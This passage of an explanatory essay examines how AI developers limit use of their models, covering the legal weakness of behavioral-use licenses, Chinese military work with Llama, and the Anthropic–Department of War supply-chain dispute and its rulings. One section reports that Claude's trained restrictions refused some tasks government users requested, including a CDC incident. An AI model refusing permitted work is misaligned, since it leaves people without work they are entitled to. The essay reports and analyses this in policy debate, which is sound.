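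Contractor and colleagues write that a developer could sue someone who breaks a license for infringement of intellectual property or for breach of contract. Infringement is the more powerful claim because copyright binds even people who never agreed to the license. But it is doubtful that copyright covers weights. US law protects only works with a human author and some creativity, and the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone is not enough. An automated training process sets the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. A developer could answer that its staff chose the data and designed the training, much as a photographer arranges a scene before the camera records it. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that weights are largely not copyrightable.

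Copyright might not help against misuse even if it covers weights. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that World of Warcraft players who ran forbidden bots had broken their contract but had not infringed copyright, since running a bot did not involve copying or any other right reserved to the copyright owner. By the same logic, someone who downloads Llama with permission and then uses it to write spam may have breached only a contract.

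A contract binds only those who accept it. Suppose a student retrains Llama and uploads the result without Meta's terms. The student has broken the agreement, but a stranger who downloads the file may never have seen the terms. US courts generally don't enforce online terms against people who had no reasonable notice of them, even if the license says that using the model counts as acceptance. Meta would then have to rely on copyright to pursue the stranger. It would have a stronger contract claim if the student had included the license.

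Meta would also have to find out about the violation. Nothing in a phishing email shows which model wrote it, so Meta depends largely on what users reveal about themselves and on tips sent to the email address it gives for reporting misuse of Llama.

Finally, someone has to enforce the license. Contractor and colleagues warn that developers who choose these licenses must be prepared to go to court or arbitration, which few academic groups can afford. A company with Meta's resources could, but it would struggle to show that it lost money when a scammer misused a free model. The scammer's victims did lose money, but they are not parties to the license. Meta can terminate the license and demand deletion, but it can't check that the user has deleted every copy.

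Meta has had more success enforcing its claims against websites than it would probably have against individual users. The weights of the first Llama leaked in March 2023, when Meta was offering them only to approved researchers. Meta sent copyright takedown notices, and GitHub removed a program for downloading the leaked files, though the files kept circulating elsewhere. Websites have good reason to comply with such notices without first settling whether weights can be copyrighted.

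### The Chinese military papers

In November 2024, Reuters reported on Chinese research papers that described military uses of Llama. One, published that June, was by researchers at three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the top research body of the People's Liberation Army. They had used about 100,000 records of military dialogue to adapt a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Researchers at a state-owned aircraft manufacturer had used Llama 2 to develop strategies for jamming enemy electronics.

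Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It also called the role of a single, outdated American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. Days later, Meta announced that it would let US defense agencies use Llama.

Meta banned military use in plain words, and these researchers ignored the ban. Meta could have terminated their license, if they had ever accepted one, but a California court's judgment would have had little effect on an institute of the Chinese military. Outsiders learned of the project only because the researchers published their work, and a less open military project might never have come to light.

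Meta may well be right that ChatBIT mattered little. The training set was small, and the papers do not establish that any unit used the tool. This supports the decision to release Llama, but it doesn't show that the license was useful. Either an old model is harmless in the army's hands and the ban was unnecessary, or it is harmful and the ban failed to keep it from the army.

### What licenses can still do

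An army is an unusually hard case. Defenders of behavioral-use licenses usually argue that most users are ordinary companies, whose lawyers read the terms and whose customers might object to a breach. This is plausible for serious misuse, but Lambert observes that almost no one complies with rules such as displaying "Built with Llama". If companies ignore an easy rule when anyone can see the breach, they may not follow the other terms either. Lambert expects many to ignore the Muse license too, and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

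Businesses that host open-weight models are easier to influence. Meta says running Muse Spark Open at home takes two high-end Macs with a terabyte of memory between them, so most people will find it easier to rent access from a hosting company. Several hosting companies offered the model on the day of its release. They can monitor and ban their users, as OpenAI does. A hosting company that knowingly served a fraud ring would also be a much better target for a lawsuit than the ring.

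Websites that distribute models can also remove them. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a forum known for abuse. Websites can set their own rules, so Hugging Face could do this without a behavioral-use license, but a license gives a website a clearer reason to act when a developer complains.

Contractor and colleagues also hope that licenses will establish norms of responsible use. The similar clauses that McDuff and colleagues found show that norms have spread among the people who write licenses, but changing how people use models is harder.

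### The open-source objection

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept licenses that forbid particular fields of use. Llama and OpenRAIL licenses therefore do not meet the definition, however sensible their restrictions are. The European Open Source AI Index lists Llama 4's license as not recognized by the initiative. Even a permissive license may not be enough to make a model open source. Amanda Brock of the industry group OpenUK praised Muse Glimmer's license but said the model was not fully open source because Meta had withheld the training data and code (Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

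Supporters of use restrictions can easily give up the label, but the practical complaint is harder to answer. Software often combines parts from dozens of sources, and if each part came with its own list of forbidden uses, a developer would have to check every list before releasing a product. The burden also falls on the wrong people. A water company with competent engineers may avoid Llama because of the critical infrastructure clause, while a criminal ignores the license.

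Some developers would not release their models without restrictions. One person McDuff and colleagues interviewed wanted to release work openly but worried about how people would use it. When developers would otherwise withhold their work, a behavioral-use license makes more research available than a purely open-source policy would.

### Switching to another model

Many leading developers have nevertheless released models without such restrictions.

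| Model | Release | License | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | MIT | None |
| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Community License | Full acceptable use policy |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Modified MIT | None, but large companies must display the model's name |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Users must obey the law |
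| Meta's Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Muse Model License | Acceptable use policy |

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a license that was closely modeled on OpenRAIL and banned all military use. Three months later, it released an updated V3 under the MIT license, which has no such ban. OpenAI's terms allow a campaign manager to write leaflets with gpt-oss but not with ChatGPT.

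Contractor and colleagues argued that developers had particular reason to control models that were expensive to recreate, such as GPT-3, which reportedly cost over $10 million to train. At the time, few organizations could build a substitute. Now a user who dislikes one developer's restrictions can often download a comparable model without them. A restriction therefore prevents misuse only if the restricted model is better for the task than every unrestricted one, or if the user doesn't bother to switch.

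Meta's most capable open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, has no such lead. Lambert placed it near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Lambert also found that Western open-weight models get far more adoption than equally good Chinese ones. Many businesses may therefore accept Meta's terms anyway, though they are not the users most likely to build weapons or run scams.

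Commercial restrictions are likely to last longer. According to Lambert, other prominent developers also require large companies to get a separate license, so that the developers can claim a share of the revenue from reselling access to their models. A developer can identify those companies, estimate what they owe and take them to court.

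## What happens when a military wants the limits removed?

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their limits on military work. OpenAI rewrote its public policy, Anthropic and Meta made exceptions for chosen customers, and Google withdrew a promise about its own conduct.

| Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Ban on "weapons development" and on "military and warfare" | Ban on harming people, including by developing or using weapons |
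| Anthropic, June 2024 | One usage policy for all customers | Exceptions for selected government agencies; bans on weapons, censorship and disinformation stay |
| Meta, November 2024 | Ban on military uses of Llama for everyone | Same text, with exceptions for US defense agencies and their contractors |
| Google, February 2025 | Pledge not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms | Pledge of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights |

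OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easier to remember and apply, and that some national security work fit its mission, such as the tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure open-source software. When The Intercept reported the change, Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the old text had plainly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law. The difference is substantial because most military work involves no weapon, and under the new text a model could plan an army's fuel deliveries or sort its intelligence reports.

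Anthropic's exceptions covered tasks such as legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, and the company said it would tailor them to each agency's mission and legal powers. In November 2024 it began supplying Claude to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a defense software company. Critics thought this was inconsistent with Anthropic's reputation for caution.

Meta argued that American open models should become the world standard before Chinese ones did. A few weeks earlier, Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker had warned in *Mind the Gap* (2024) against building military systems on any commercial model, because these models contain personal data and give adversaries ways to attack them.

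Google made its pledge in 2018, when thousands of employees protested a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. It limited what Google would build, and customers had never agreed to it. Google's executives explained its removal by citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Human Rights Watch replied that the reversal showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

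### Anthropic's two remaining bans

Anthropic kept loosening its terms for defense users until only two major restrictions were in dispute. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, through Anthropic's partners. By January 2026, the policy for these users allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

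Lin found that this policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the scoring system could not block anything. Once the department had deployed a model, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down.

Anthropic would therefore have had to learn of a breach from a contractor, a whistleblower or a newspaper, much as outsiders learned of the Chinese army's work with Llama. The ban could still have had some effect, because military lawyers read contracts and a contractor who knows the terms may refuse to build a forbidden system. But Anthropic was relying on the military to follow the terms in good faith.

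The department had accepted both bans for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, while discussing Claude's use on its GenAI.mil platform, the department asked for an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

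Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

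Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called these concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, a finding that excludes a supplier from defense systems on security grounds. Although that designation would treat Claude as a security risk, Hegseth also threatened to treat it as essential by using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

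Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. A day later, Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

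### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified systems on February 27. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract nevertheless lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes".

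The contract language OpenAI published is narrower than the company's red lines. It forbids using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. The department's directive on such weapons calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force but does not ban them outright. So if the department approves an autonomous weapon under its own rules, this clause seems to add nothing. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, since it covers only decisions that already require human approval.

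The original surveillance clause also relied on existing law. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with the listed legal authorities. US agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, so a contract that forbids only illegal surveillance may still permit a lot of surveillance.

OpenAI and the department amended the agreement on March 2. The new text prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, explicitly including the use of purchased personal data. This probably goes beyond existing law, but it covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not protect an American whose messages the department collects while watching a foreigner. The sentence with the ban also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the department's lawyers could argue that lawful surveillance remains allowed. According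 to OpenAI, the department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy cannot weaken these terms, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the weapons directive, but the sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date.

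OpenAI has much stronger technical controls than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, it operates and updates its own classifiers, and its employees with security clearances work alongside the department. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which the agreement does not allow. This is an obstacle for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its connection, but less of one for a weapon with a reliable data link. Classifiers are also limited, because a request to rank 40 vehicles by threat looks the same whether an officer will review the list or a missile system will act on it.

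OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. The agreement gives OpenAI a better chance of noticing a forbidden use than Anthropic had, but it forbids less.

Other suppliers accepted similar terms. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses of its models in classified systems. According to The Information, Google signed a classified contract in April that allowed its models to be used for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly said the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If these reports are accurate, Google's contract states how the models should be used but lets the department decide whether it is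 complying.

### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Section 3252 of title 10 covers sensitive national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under it.

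| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026, by 2–1 |
| Winner | Anthropic | The government |
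| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | Refusal of a contract term, not speech, caused the exclusion |
| Notice | Anthropic had a right to respond beforehand | A response afterward was enough |

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. The department had relied on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned of backdoors and said Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. The government later dropped the backdoor claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also found no authority for Hegseth's order that contractors cut all business ties with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The department could still choose another supplier.

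The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) looked instead at the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude through training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. Lin had discussed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and gave it little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

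Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held them irrelevant. The majority answered Anthropic's point that it has no kill switch by noting that the company shapes each new version and the department cannot keep using an old one forever. This fairly describes the department's dependence on its supplier, but by Lin's account the department tests each new model before deployment, which would give it a chance to catch unwanted behavior.

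Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic, quotes her conclusion that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On this reading, a supplier that openly states and enforces its restrictions is not a supply chain risk. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

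The dissent seems more persuasive on the statute, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. The majority's definition could also apply well beyond Anthropic. OpenAI runs classifiers that can block the department's requests, and it can update them at any time, so it has more ongoing control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The department agreed to that arrangement, but under the majority's reading, a later secretary who disliked it might be able to call it a risk.

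The different definitions explain how Anthropic could win under one law and lose under the other. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the definitions do not explain the disagreement over free speech, where both courts considered largely the same events. As quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the department acted only when the company rejected the clause. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions were just as old, and that officials raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. In his announcement, Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

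The timing can't settle this, because Amodei's statement of February 26 both refused the contract term and publicly criticized the department, so the burden of proof mattered. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, which meant the government had to prove it would have done the same without that speech. Lin held that the government had not proved this. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Henderson did not reach the question, because Henderson had already found that the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

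On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The section 4713 designation stands for now.

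### Who should set the limits?

The best argument against private limits is that elected governments, not companies, are accountable for military decisions. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told the D.C. Circuit that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a similar view, telling employees that they do not get to weigh in on military operations, according to CNBC.

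Two episodes in the Anthropic dispute lend this argument some support. Michael said Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its bans if the department called in real time to ask. No commander could sensibly depend on calling a software company during a missile attack. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later assured the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. But an official planning the next operation might reasonably want more certainty.

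Hegseth overstated Anthropic's power when he described the bans as a "veto power" over the military. The company could refuse to supply a product for certain purposes, but it couldn't prevent an operation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth had told him there were many to choose from. The complaint would be stronger if only one company could supply a capability the military needed, but even then Congress has passed laws for obtaining essential goods, including the Defense Production Act.

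Suppliers also know things about their models that a customer may not. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons rested on its own testing of Claude, and a manufacturer that expects its product to fail in a particular use has good reason not to sell it for that use. This argument should weaken as models become more reliable, and the department can run its own tests. The argument is also weaker for surveillance than for weapons. Anthropic cited a technical risk that Claude would collect too much, but its main concern was that the law had fallen behind the technology. A software company has no special authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should permit.

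The appeal to elected government is weaker on surveillance, however, because the government would be watching the voters who are supposed to hold it to account, and they can't easily judge a secret program. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic for related reasons, stressing in their filing how much data the department and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026). A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a privacy law, but it may be the only restraint in place when officials ask for the system.

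Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, has argued that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or a company, should set the rules for military AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill in March 2026 that would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for killing without human authorization, domestic mass surveillance and launching nuclear weapons. A statute would have advantages over Anthropic's bans because the Pentagon couldn't escape it by changing suppliers or downloading an open-weight model, and inspectors general and congressional committees with access to classified programs could check compliance.

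Congress may take years to agree on such a law, and it could choose to permit what Anthropic refused. Companies could still turn down work they considered wrong or unsafe, provided the government could not punish them for it. Legislation would also strengthen the contracts OpenAI and others have already signed, because a use that Congress prohibits is no longer a lawful purpose.
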